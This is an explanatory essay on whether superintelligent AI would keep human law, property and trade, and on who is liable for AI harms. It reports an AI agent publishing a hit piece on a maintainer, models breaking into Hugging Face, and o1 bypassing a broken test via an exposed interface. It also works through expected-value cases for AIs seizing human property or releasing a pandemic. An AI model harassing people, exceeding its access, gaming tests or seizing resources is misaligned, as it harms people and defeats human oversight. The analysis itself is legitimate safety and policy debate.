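# Whether advanced AI could make law and markets obsolete, and whether anyone can be held accountable for it

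## What law and markets do, and why they are obeyed

Law and markets are the main institutions that help strangers trade and avoid harming one another. Both work on parties that need something from others, have something to lose and can be punished. Companies now sell AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Some of these companies also aim to build superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether law and markets would constrain such a system, and about who would be accountable for its actions.

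A small case from February 2026 already raises part of the problem. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun, which an AI agent appeared to be running. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, it had searched his earlier contributions and used them to portray him as hypocritical and selfish. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had supervised it with replies of five to ten words. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it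 before it was posted. Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

Suppose the operator told the truth. Shambaugh could not sue the agent, because it is software with no money and no standing in court, and he did not know the operator's name. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This agent was weak, and its operator could have shut it down on any of the six days it kept running after the post appeared. A superintelligence's victim might have the same trouble finding a defendant, and the police and courts might also be unable to stop the system or take anything from it.

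### What the rules and prices are for

Property rules give someone control over a thing and keep everyone else from using it without permission. The philosopher David Hume gave the usual justification in "Of Justice", the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that people should keep what they make or improve, because otherwise they would have little reason to work at it, and that they should be able to transfer it by consent, because that makes commerce possible. Contract law covers the time between a promise and its performance. For example, a builder can order timber in March for a house that the buyer pays for in June, and either can sue if the other breaks the contract.

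Tort law deals with harm between people who may have no contract with each other. For example, a cyclist knocked down by a careless van driver can claim the hospital bill from the driver. Criminal law adds punishment on behalf of the public. For serious offences, prosecutors must usually prove a state of mind such as intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when a program carried out the act.

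Prices, by contrast, guide how much people buy and produce. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up, some drinkers switch to tea, and growers elsewhere plant more, though few of them hear about the frost. No official has to work out who should drink less. But this depends on laws against theft, since few people would pay for coffee they could take without consequence.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

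Negligence and strict liability are two of the rules that settle most questions of liability for harm. Negligence is liability for harm that comes from failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver hits someone while reading a text message. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, and courts reserve it for activities that stay dangerous even when people do them properly. Keeping wild animals is one example. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, an article on the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, gives blasting with explosives as another.

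Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that someone else committed, most often an employer for an employee. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival, because then he is no longer doing the club's work.

Legal personhood and limited liability determine whom a claimant can sue and how much there is to collect. A legal person is any entity, human or not, that can hold rights and duties in its own name. A restaurant company, for example, can own its ovens, sign its lease and be sued. Limited liability protects its investors' other assets. If a food-poisoning claim ruins the company, an investor who put in $10,000 loses that money, but the poisoned customer has no claim on the investor's house.

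AI systems are not legal persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from that premise, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the taskforce's view, a claimant cannot hold the system itself responsible, though people and businesses may be liable for harm connected with its use. Weil describes American law similarly. An AI agent is not an employee, so the bouncer rule does not apply to it, and the victim currently has to show, in general, that some human or company was careless.

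### Why anyone obeys

Economists usually begin with deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. In this view offenders need not differ from other people in their basic motives. Their costs and benefits differ. If *G* is the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of being sanctioned and *S* the size of the sanction, then an offender who keeps the gain either way expects to end up with *G* − *pS*. The threat deters him only if

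*p* × *S* > *G*.

A factory can save $100,000 by leaving out a filter. If inspectors catch one offender in ten and the fine is $600,000, the expected fine is $60,000, so the factory leaves the filter out. If they catch two in ten, the expected fine rises to $120,000 and the factory installs the filter. Doubling the fine would have the same effect in this example, although Becker noted a common belief among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a heavier punishment. A company also cannot pay a fine larger than its assets (lawyers call a party that cannot pay "judgment-proof").

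The formula has gaps when applied to an AI system. It is unclear what *S* would be for something that has no bank account and can't be imprisoned, and *p* falls as the offender gets better at hiding what it did.

Fear of punishment also poorly explains why most people keep most rules. In *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart lists other motives: calculation of long-term interest, concern for others, and respect for the rules themselves. He gives sanctions a supporting role, which is to assure people who would obey anyway that cheats will not take advantage of them. He calls the result "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system".

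Much of this voluntary compliance comes from reputation and mutual need. A plumber who overcharges one customer in a small town loses the neighbours' business too. A dairy and a supermarket could each cheat the other on one delivery, but both want to keep trading. People also follow norms they have internalised, even when nobody is watching. Most shoppers, for example, would not steal from an unattended stall.

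These motives depend on power in different ways. Sanctions require enforcers who are stronger than the offender. Reputation restrains only someone who cannot shed his identity and who wants other people's custom or good opinion. The operator of MJ Rathbun was anonymous, so he had little reputation to lose. Mutual need ends when one side can make for itself whatever it used to buy. An internalised norm, by contrast, does not weaken as its holder grows stronger, but it would restrain an AI system only if training gave the system such a norm and the norm lasted.

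### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume tested his account of justice by changing one fact about human life at a time. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would divide up goods. If each person cared about others as much as about himself, promises would be pointless, because people would help each other without them. In a shipwreck or a siege, people may seize what they need to live. He concluded that the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and lapse when conditions make them useless.

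In another of these experiments, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. In his view, we ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". If superintelligence arrives, humans may be in the creatures' position, keeping their houses and savings only as long as a stronger party lets them.

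Hume's own examples offer little reassurance about how much the gentle treatment is worth. He thought animals already depended on it. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they called Indians had tempted them to imagine the gap was as wide as that between humans and animals, and that they had then abandoned both justice and humanity. His remarks on women are more encouraging. He wrote that men acting together had the force to keep women without property, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. So a weaker group may do tolerably well if the stronger one is divided, which would matter in a world with several rival AI systems.

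Hume treats need separately from strength. He imagines beings who can each survive and reproduce alone and who have no dealings with one another. Mutual restraint would not benefit them, so they would not practise it. A being strong enough to crush its neighbours might still want what they produce, which would give it some reason to leave them their tools and their incentive to work.

### Hart's approximate equality

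Hart asked what any legal system must contain if its members want to go on living. He based his answer on five plain facts about people: they are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in power, limited in their altruism, short of resources, and imperfect in understanding and self-control. He gave particular weight to the second, which he called "approximate equality". Although people differ a good deal in strength and intelligence, no one can dominate the others for long without help. *Laws and Morals* notes that even the strongest must sleep at times. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept limits in return for the same limits on others.

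Rough equality of strength is also why sanctions work. The people willing to uphold the law can normally overpower those who break it. If some people were vastly stronger than others, Hart argued, the lawbreakers might win, and attempts to punish them could do as much damage as the crimes. The weak would then submit to the strong on whatever terms they could get. Several strongmen might hold territory, fight now and then, and accept rules about matters not worth a war. Hart thought relations between states already looked like this, because organised sanctions had been impossible for centuries and law was confined to issues no state considered vital.

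Hart's condition concerns what an individual can do *without co-operation*, so it is consistent with the fact that a bank can outspend any depositor and a government can outgun any citizen. Both can still lose in court. A bank acts through employees, who can refuse an order and whom a court can fine or jail. An AI system would be similarly vulnerable if it depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories, but not if its own machines could do all of this. Whether the law could constrain such systems therefore depends a good deal on how long they would go on needing people.

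Neither philosopher shows that law itself would disappear among very unequal beings. Hart wrote that a viable society must protect some of its members but need not protect all of them, and he cited slave-owning societies, whose masters could carefully respect one another's claims. AI systems of similar strength could keep contracts among themselves while giving humans none of that protection. Hart's argument also assumes that the parties want to survive, as people generally do, but whether software would is an open question.

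### Three kinds of obsolescence

"Obsolete" can mean several things here, and the evidence for each is different.

An institution can be *overpowered*. When a militia holds a town, for example, the judge of the town court may be right about the law, but nobody can carry out her orders. Hart's strongmen are another example. The sign that an institution has been overpowered is open defiance that goes unpunished.

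An institution can be *superseded*, meaning that people stop using it because something else does its job better. Hume thought a society of perfectly benevolent people would not need contracts, and that a good marriage came close to not needing separate property. This can happen without anyone being defeated. If an AI system settled disputes faster and more fairly than judges, people might stop filing lawsuits, and it would be odd to call that a loss before asking who controls the new system.

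An institution can also be *hollowed out*, keeping its form after losing its function. Acts of Parliament still need the British monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since the early eighteenth century. Hume's phrase for property rules in a world of unlimited plenty, "an idle ceremonial", fits this case. Hollowing out is the hardest of the three to detect, because courts stay open and markets still produce prices while the decisions that matter are made elsewhere.

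### Three targets of accountability

From here on, accountability means a duty to explain one's conduct and to bear a sanction or pay for harm, backed by someone able to enforce it. When an AI system causes harm, that duty could fall on the developer (the company that built and trained it), the deployer (the company or person who put it to use), or the AI itself.

Sometimes the deployer is easy to find. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire staff for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city ran the service. Finding the deployer is harder when one agent divides a task among thousands of others. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that by the end no human can easily reconstruct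 the chain of decisions.

Weinstock and two colleagues propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner who can answer for them, two criteria taken from medieval English animal law. They compare MyCity to a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, which is riskier but still has an owner. A freely copied open-source model is a fox. A dangerous system with no accountable owner is a wolf, and the medieval response to wolves was to kill them. Farrar offers the Hugging Face breach as one version of the wolf scenario, but this seems wrong about accountability, since a solvent developer had already identified itself.

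Developers and deployers also try to shift the duty onto each other. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a US Senate bill that would expose both to civil and criminal liability. It compares the bill with one large AI provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Whichever party is liable, a court would be dealing with people and companies, who own things, want to stay in business and are no stronger than the state, so Hart's equality still holds for them even if it fails for the AI.

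Legal sanctions against an AI system itself exist only in proposals. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in its 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). One response would be to make the system a legal person, but Legal Futures reports the Commission's caveat that somebody would first have to devise a way to sanction an AI system that committed a crime. The discussion paper contains no proposals for reform.

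## The view that powerful AIs would keep human law and property

The threat of punishment weakens as AI systems grow stronger than the people policing them, and so does Hart's approximate equality. A few writers think law could survive this because AIs would need it to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post he wrote after a workshop on advanced AI. He thought it mattered more that future robots kept the law than that they had the right values, which most of the experts at the workshop had agreed were very important.

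### Retiring among richer strangers

Hanson asks his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for cheap goods, demand for their skills, and safety from theft and violence, and few would compare how the inhabitants answered a survey about values. A retiree living on savings would worry less about demand for his skills, but he would still want low prices and secure property.

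Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, people will be like retirees, with little labour to sell but still owning assets. In such a rich economy, even a modest holding could pay for a comfortable life. This requires the robots to respect human property. Hanson hopes they will settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

Law also has a practical advantage over values because outsiders can check whether someone is complying. An auditor can find out whether a bank has a depositor's money, even if the depositor cannot tell whether the bank's directors care about her. Similarly, people could see whether an AI paid its debts, but everyone except its developer would have to take the developer's word about its values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson argues that peace between distant strangers already depends much more on commitments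 and on monitoring key acts than on empathy. Law's advantage shrinks if an AI can hide its acts as well as its motives.

That post was a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run if an AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson answered that people already live peacefully beside foreigners whose values differ from theirs. In a later journal reply, he compared the problem to a conflict between generations. The old grow weaker while the young take over the economy, yet in rich countries strangers usually keep the promises that retirees depend on. He proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining contract law in general.

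In *The Singularity*, his response to the symposium on his paper, Chalmers objected that the power gap between AIs and humans would be far larger than the gap between young and old. Humans might have too little to offer, and AIs might have little reason to respect human law. Whether AIs respected it would depend on their values, so Hanson's proposal would still need those values to be right.

### One AI against the law

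A paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI with a goal nobody shares, wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that such an AI, if it had roughly human abilities, would do better inside the legal system than outside it, provided the law let it own property and trade. It could work and spend its income on paperclips. If it stole instead, someone might catch it and switch it off, and it would then get no paperclips.

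An earlier post, *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024), extends the argument to more capable systems. It argues that a very skilled AI could earn very high wages, while a plan to seize power might fail and would be more likely to leak the more allies it needed. Barnett accepts that none of this would restrain an AI that wanted to steal as an end in itself, but thinks few possible goals are like that.

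The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argued that if an AI can make more paperclips by owning property than by owning nothing, it might make even more by also committing undetected crimes. In his example, an AI has a contract with people who are mismanaging their side of it. The AI expects to double its wealth if it secretly releases a pandemic that kills them, with a 40% chance of being caught.

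Suppose that being caught would cost the AI everything it owns. Releasing the pandemic would then give it a 60% chance of doubling its wealth and a 40% chance of losing it all, so its expected wealth would be 1.2 times what it has now. An AI that cared only about expected wealth would release the pandemic. By Becker's deterrence condition, the authorities would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it.

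Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things. Byrnes replied that the bargain in his example would be extortion. The AI could not safely announce that it was ready to start a pandemic, and if people paid it not to, another AI could make the same threat five minutes later.

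Barnett's argument is therefore convincing only for AIs that someone can catch. If human police could not catch them, other AIs would have to, and those AIs would need a reason to act on behalf of human victims.

### All the AIs against the humans

Barnett separates theft by one AI, which the law can punish, from a collective decision by AIs to take what humans own. He thinks a shared norm would deter AIs from the second. Each AI could expect to become old and weak as new models surpassed it, so it would not want a norm that let the strong rob the weak. A commenter objected that a single AI's theft would hardly affect the norm, so each might as well steal before the others did. Barnett answered that no AI could carry out a mass seizure alone, so the AIs would have to decide on it together, and that decision would set the precedent.

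The writer Guive Assadi develops this idea in *The case for AI property rights*, describing secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. In a coordination game, each player does best by acting as the others do, and a focal point is the choice each expects the others to make. British drivers keep left because they expect oncoming drivers to do so, though keeping right would work just as well if everyone did it. Likewise, owners leave one another's property alone and keep investing as long as they expect others to do the same.

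Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he estimates at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. He grants that they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but he thinks the larger reason is that such expropriation (taking property without consent or fair payment) would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. People in other states would fear that theirs might be next, and would stop building things they expected to lose.

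This argument does not depend on humans being useful, because AIs would protect their own holdings by leaving idle human owners alone. Assadi contrasts it with Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which relies on gains from trade between humans and AIs.

The AI researcher Katja Grace first doubted Hanson's claim, then partly changed her mind. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. A would-be robber has to win over members who hold most of the group's power before the rest find out and punish him. Everyone he approaches has a reason to report him. Even those who could join safely would then belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. Neither obstacle depends on human psychology, so Grace thinks both could hold among AIs. She is less sure about two other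 obstacles, compassion and conformity, which AIs might not have to the same degree.

### The price of taking five units

Suppose AIs own 100 units of wealth and humans own 5. The AIs can seize the 5 without a fight, but doing so raises by *q* the chance that all property becomes insecure, in which case they lose their own 100. They gain 5 and expect to lose *q* × 100, so seizure pays only if

*q* × 100 < 5,

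that is, if *q* is below 5 percentage points. (The figure is about 4.8 points if they would lose the seized units too.) If general insecurity would destroy only half of the AIs' wealth, the threshold doubles to 10 points.

The threshold also rises with the amount humans own. If humans held 50 units, AIs would gain by seizing them unless doing so raised the risk by at least 50 points. If humans owned more than the AIs did, as they would at the start, fear of the precedent could not protect them on this arithmetic, however large the risk. At that stage humans would have other protection, because AIs would still need human workers and human police could still stop them. The danger would come once AIs were strong enough to win and humans still owned a great deal. The deterrent Assadi describes therefore protects humans best once they are relatively poor. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted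 the day after *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson made the related point that organising a seizure takes resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile.

The size of *q* depends on how the AIs interpret the seizure, even if their strength and the humans' wealth stay the same. Suppose humans and AIs own shares in the same companies, and some people have merged partly with machines. Nobody can then say exactly where "human property" ends, and many AIs will wonder whether their own property will be seized next. If *q* is 8 points and the AIs gain 5 from the seizure, they expect to end up 3 worse off. If courts instead keep separate registers for human and AI property, each AI can see that its property is not the kind being seized. Then *q* might be only 1 point, and the AIs come out 4 ahead.

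Grace gives two reasons why a clear boundary between humans and AIs is dangerous. It leads each AI to expect that the others will join in a seizure, so they can act together without a conspiracy that could be exposed. It also makes the seizure look like a special case that is unlikely to be repeated. She therefore thinks it would be terrible to apply different laws to humans and AIs from the start, and that humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures. Hanson gave similar advice in a 1994 essay, which he quotes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He wrote that short people do not kill all the tall people partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall.

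### Whether AIs could leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to find it easy to respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine two AIs that agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating first. Nothing in that agreement requires them to treat most of the Earth as human property. They argue that robbing humans would not give an AI a reputation for theft among other AIs, just as taking eggs from hens does not give a farmer one among his neighbours. They point out that people ignored the property of other cultures until fairly recently.

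They add that AIs may not need to judge one another by past conduct. One AI might inspect another's mind to check whether it was trustworthy, or two might jointly build a third that they both trusted to represent them. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. In the example, inspection would push *q* towards zero. If an AI could verify that its partners would never rob it, it would have no reason to be alarmed when they robbed someone else.

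Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one side might hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Even with better coordination, AIs would still have some uncertainty about what other AIs would do, and past behaviour would be evidence. He also asks why the split should fall between AIs and humans when AIs will differ greatly from one another and many will belong to organisations that include people. His example is Amazon, which coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach but does not take his stock.

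The comparison with hens is weaker than it looks because, as Barnett notes, humans share no legal system with animals and cannot make contracts with them. People would already hold deeds, shares and debts in the system that AIs joined, and some AIs would have bought their assets from humans. A court that cancelled every human title could cast doubt on those purchases. But a careful lawmaker could solve this problem, for instance by confirming every sale made before a certain date.

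If there were only one powerful AI, it would have nobody to fear, and none of these replies would help, as Assadi accepts. Whether one system could get that far ahead depends partly on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress would accelerate itself. Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But he puts the chance of a runaway software explosion at only 5–10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it happened and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether a single AI would dominate, but they expect humans to lose their property either way.

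### Who kept their property and who lost it

Barnett notes that some weak groups, such as retired people and small nations, do keep their wealth. Assadi adds that even conquerors seldom take everything: some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they defeated.

Grace warns against reading too much into the safety of the elderly, because most people would not want to rob them even if they could. Retirees also vote, and many have working children. AIs might have no such affection for humans, and the fear of growing old would restrain them only if they expected to keep their own property after newer models replaced them. She suggests looking instead at people the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that they usually fare much better than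 they would without law, but says she has not studied the question extensively.

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins economies is Soviet "War Communism", when, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. Output collapsed, and Lenin abandoned the policy. But the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, during a civil war. The episode is weak evidence of what would happen if AIs took a small share of wealth from owners who produced nothing.

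The dissolution of the English monasteries is a closer test. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed them and took their land, which the monks did not get back. The monks had lived largely on rents and had no army, so they were in much the same position as Hanson's retirees. The precedent spread, since the Crown soon also took the chantries, which were endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. But England still had property law. Lay landowners kept their estates, and many bought monastic land cheaply enough to become firm supporters of the new arrangement.

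The Cherokee lost their land in the 1830s despite having treaties with the United States and adopting settled farming. Assadi argues that removing them was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises and the wars with them became worse. That harm was real, but the loss of trust stayed within the excluded group, Native Americans, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. White settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk.

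Assadi concedes one clear case in which total expropriation benefited the expropriators, the British colonisation of Tasmania. The islanders had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets a weaker one, and that AIs that develop gradually inside human institutions are a different case. The monks are a problem for this conclusion, because they had lived inside English institutions for centuries. Integration probably helps, but it did not save the monks, whom everyone could identify and whose land many people wanted.

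A group can also lose its wealth without anyone breaking the law. The Indian princes received a constitutional guarantee of annual payments when their states joined independent India, but Parliament abolished the payments by constitutional amendment in 1971. Hanson admits in his journal reply that taxation and hyperinflation sometimes dilute retirement promises. A reader of his *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined trillions of AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidise everyone already breathing and charge newcomers the market price. Humans might then die out even though the AIs had kept property law.

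### Evidence that would move each side

Some of the disagreement is about facts that people could observe before any AI was strong enough to seize property. Assadi's case would weaken if *r* turned out to be well above 1 even with a fixed supply of chips, if one developer's systems pulled far ahead of all others, or if AIs from rival developers learned to verify one another's intentions reliably. It would count in his favour if that verification kept failing, or if many AIs of similar strength worked in mixed organisations for a long time.

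Researchers could test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the hens more directly by showing AI agents the record of a possible trading partner that had cheated humans but never another AI, and seeing whether the agents still trusted it. Agents that refused to trade would be treating theft from humans as a warning that the partner might cheat them too, and Assadi's argument depends on AIs reacting this way.

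But such a result would be hard to interpret in today's systems. Developers train them on human writing, in which cheats are generally untrustworthy, so a refusal might reflect an inherited norm rather than a calculation about the agent's own safety. Barnett would welcome either explanation, since he expects AIs to respect human property for both cultural and practical reasons. If the norm explained the refusal, though, humans would be relying on the AIs' values, as Chalmers said they would. A better experiment would vary how clearly the agents could distinguish human victims from AI ones. If they trusted the cheat more as the distinction became clearer, the boundary that Grace feared would already be affecting their behaviour.

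## The view that a superior AI would have no need of human law or trade

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might be beyond punishment and need nothing from people. Humans would have no leverage to enforce their rights against it, and they would be too slow and unskilled to be worth including in its deals.

### A city run by mice

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding law puts mice in charge. The mice run across a board marked with options, and the human residents have to carry out whatever the mice choose. The mice also own most of the city's property. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this arrangement is too unstable to last and predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, though they do not claim to know when this would happen or what government would follow.

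However, weak owners sometimes keep large estates. A six-year-old heir cannot run a farm or throw out a dishonest trustee, yet most trustees don't steal the farm, because a court can punish them and its power does not depend on the child's. The mice have no such court, but if a stronger neighbouring state enforced the city's charter, the residents might go on obeying them for years. The mice are a good comparison for humans only if nobody else is willing and able to hold a superintelligence to the law.

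### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even an AI that nobody could punish might leave people alone because it gained from trading with them. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that a party can gain from trade even if it is better than its partner at everything, a principle they call comparative advantage.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or repair 50 machines in a day, while a human engineer can produce one design or repair five machines. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up two designs for each repair it does, while the engineer gives up only a fifth of a design. If the AI needs five repairs and does them itself, it has time left for 90 designs. If it gives the engineer five designs in exchange for the repairs, it can make 100 and keep 95. The engineer ends the day with five designs instead of one.

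Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that people read too much into this result. A seller also needs the buyer to have no cheaper source. If running a repair robot cost the AI a tenth of a design per repair, the AI would pay the engineer at most half a design for his day's work. Ricardo's argument doesn't ensure that a worker's best wage will cover his food. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars had made their work worth less than their hay.

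Unlike horses, people can own land or shares, and could live on the income after their labour had lost its value, as Hanson's retirees do, so long as they kept that property. Ricardo's argument assumes they would keep it. It compares trading with not trading, and omits the possibility of taking the other side's property. Suppose the land and electricity that support the engineer could instead run machines that make 20 designs a day. The AI would gain five designs a day by hiring him and 20 by removing him. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who could get more from taking the land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

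### When seizure pays more than trade

Suppose trade with humans brings an AI 1 unit a year, starting now, and the AI values a unit next year at 0.95 of a unit today. The whole stream is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

If trading with humans would bring an AI 20 units, and seizing what they own would bring it 100 minus the cost of the conflict, *C*, then the AI gains more by seizing whenever *C* is below 80. At a *C* of 30, for example, seizure is worth 70, so the AI seizes. Above 80, it keeps trading. *C* includes anything police, courts or rival AIs could do to the AI, so weaker enforcement makes seizure more attractive even if the AI's goals stay the same.

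Patience makes the AI more likely to seize property in this example, because it bears the losses from conflict once and collects the income indefinitely. A patient AI also puts more value on future income from trade, but seized land and power stations produce income every year too. Suppose the 100 units are the value of 5 units a year for ever. If the AI values next year's unit at 0.99 instead of 0.95, trade is worth 100 units and the seized property 500. Seizure is then much better than trade, even after subtracting the 90 units lost in the conflict.

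The cost may also fall as the AI gets stronger. Suppose *C* is 90 now and will be 30 in five years. An AI that trades until then and seizes afterwards gets about 59 units in today's terms, compared with 20 for trading for ever and 10 for seizing at once. It would trade reliably for five years, so people could infer little from its record about what it would do in the sixth.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI would trade or take over. Yudkowsky considered an AI that already had a decisive lead and did not share human values. He put the value to it of sharing technology and trading at 10, and of taking over the universe at 1,000. On those figures, if a failed attempt left it with nothing, it would try at any chance of success above 1%. The numbers are only illustrative, and the assumption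 of a decisive lead matters more. Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade, but he asked why AI would lead to such a war when earlier technologies had mostly spread within "systems of peace and property".

### An economy run on strength

Economists have also modelled what would happen to goods if nobody respected property. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, rank people by strength and let each take anything a weaker person holds. The supply of goods is fixed, and each person can consume only a limited amount. They call a distribution of goods a jungle equilibrium when nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker person.

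Suppose three people want three houses. The strongest takes her favourite, the next strongest chooses from the other two, and the weakest gets the last one, though he may prefer the first. The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, because nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Economists often praise markets for the same property, and Rubinstein says in his closing comments that he meant the model partly to show how little that praise means.

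In another of their examples, a chief who cares only about gold sells houses to merchants. The richest merchant gets the house that the strongest person would take in the jungle, the second richest gets the next, and so on. A rich but defenceless person would therefore choose first under law and last without it. If AIs stopped respecting human property, the economy could carry on with humans choosing last.

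How much would be left for humans depends on how much everyone ahead of them could use. Suppose there are 100 units of energy, one AI can use 50, and a weaker AI can use 30. Humans come last and get the remaining 20. If the stronger AI builds enough machines to use 90, the weaker AI takes the other 10 and humans get nothing. Both outcomes are efficient. Piccione and Rubinstein note that without limits on consumption the strongest would take everything. They defend the limits on the ground that people can physically consume only so much, but an AI that can build more machines has no obvious limit of this kind.

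By design, the model leaves out where strength comes from, the resources needed to use force, and whether the weak can form alliances. All three could help humans. An AI might not bother to seize something if doing so took too many resources, and an alliance could overturn the ranking of strength. Even within the model, the strict order of choosing depends on the exact assumptions. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, found that slightly looser assumptions about tastes and consumption allow other outcomes, because a stronger person takes from only one weaker person at a time.

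Rubinstein writes that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker party can be persuaded to hand over its goods without a fight. Much of *C*, the cost of force, therefore comes from doubt about who would win, and *C* might be very small for an AI with an obvious lead.

### Whether an AI would ever have enough

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky estimated in reply that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but that is not a reason to expect him to do it.

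But keeping humans alive would take so little energy that an AI would need to care about them only slightly to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs roughly 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky accepts this, but his argument is about AIs that do not care about people at all, and he thinks developers do not know how to train an AI to care. On that view, human survival depends on training, and neither the size of the solar system nor the benefits of trade would protect people if that training failed.

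A developer might instead try to build an AI that is satisfied with little. Yudkowsky thinks competition would work against this, because companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and those AIs have to persist when their first attempt fails. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target server failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a control interface left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to work for it, because that could take the least effort.

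The o1 test is better evidence that an AI will persist at a task than that it will want unlimited resources. A chess program plays hard to win but has no use for a second board. An AI could work just as hard at a task that needed little energy and came to an end. Yudkowsky would reply that a complicated set of goals is likely to include at least one that more energy would always serve a little better. That is possible, but a test on a single task cannot show it.

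### Whether one system could outgrow the rest

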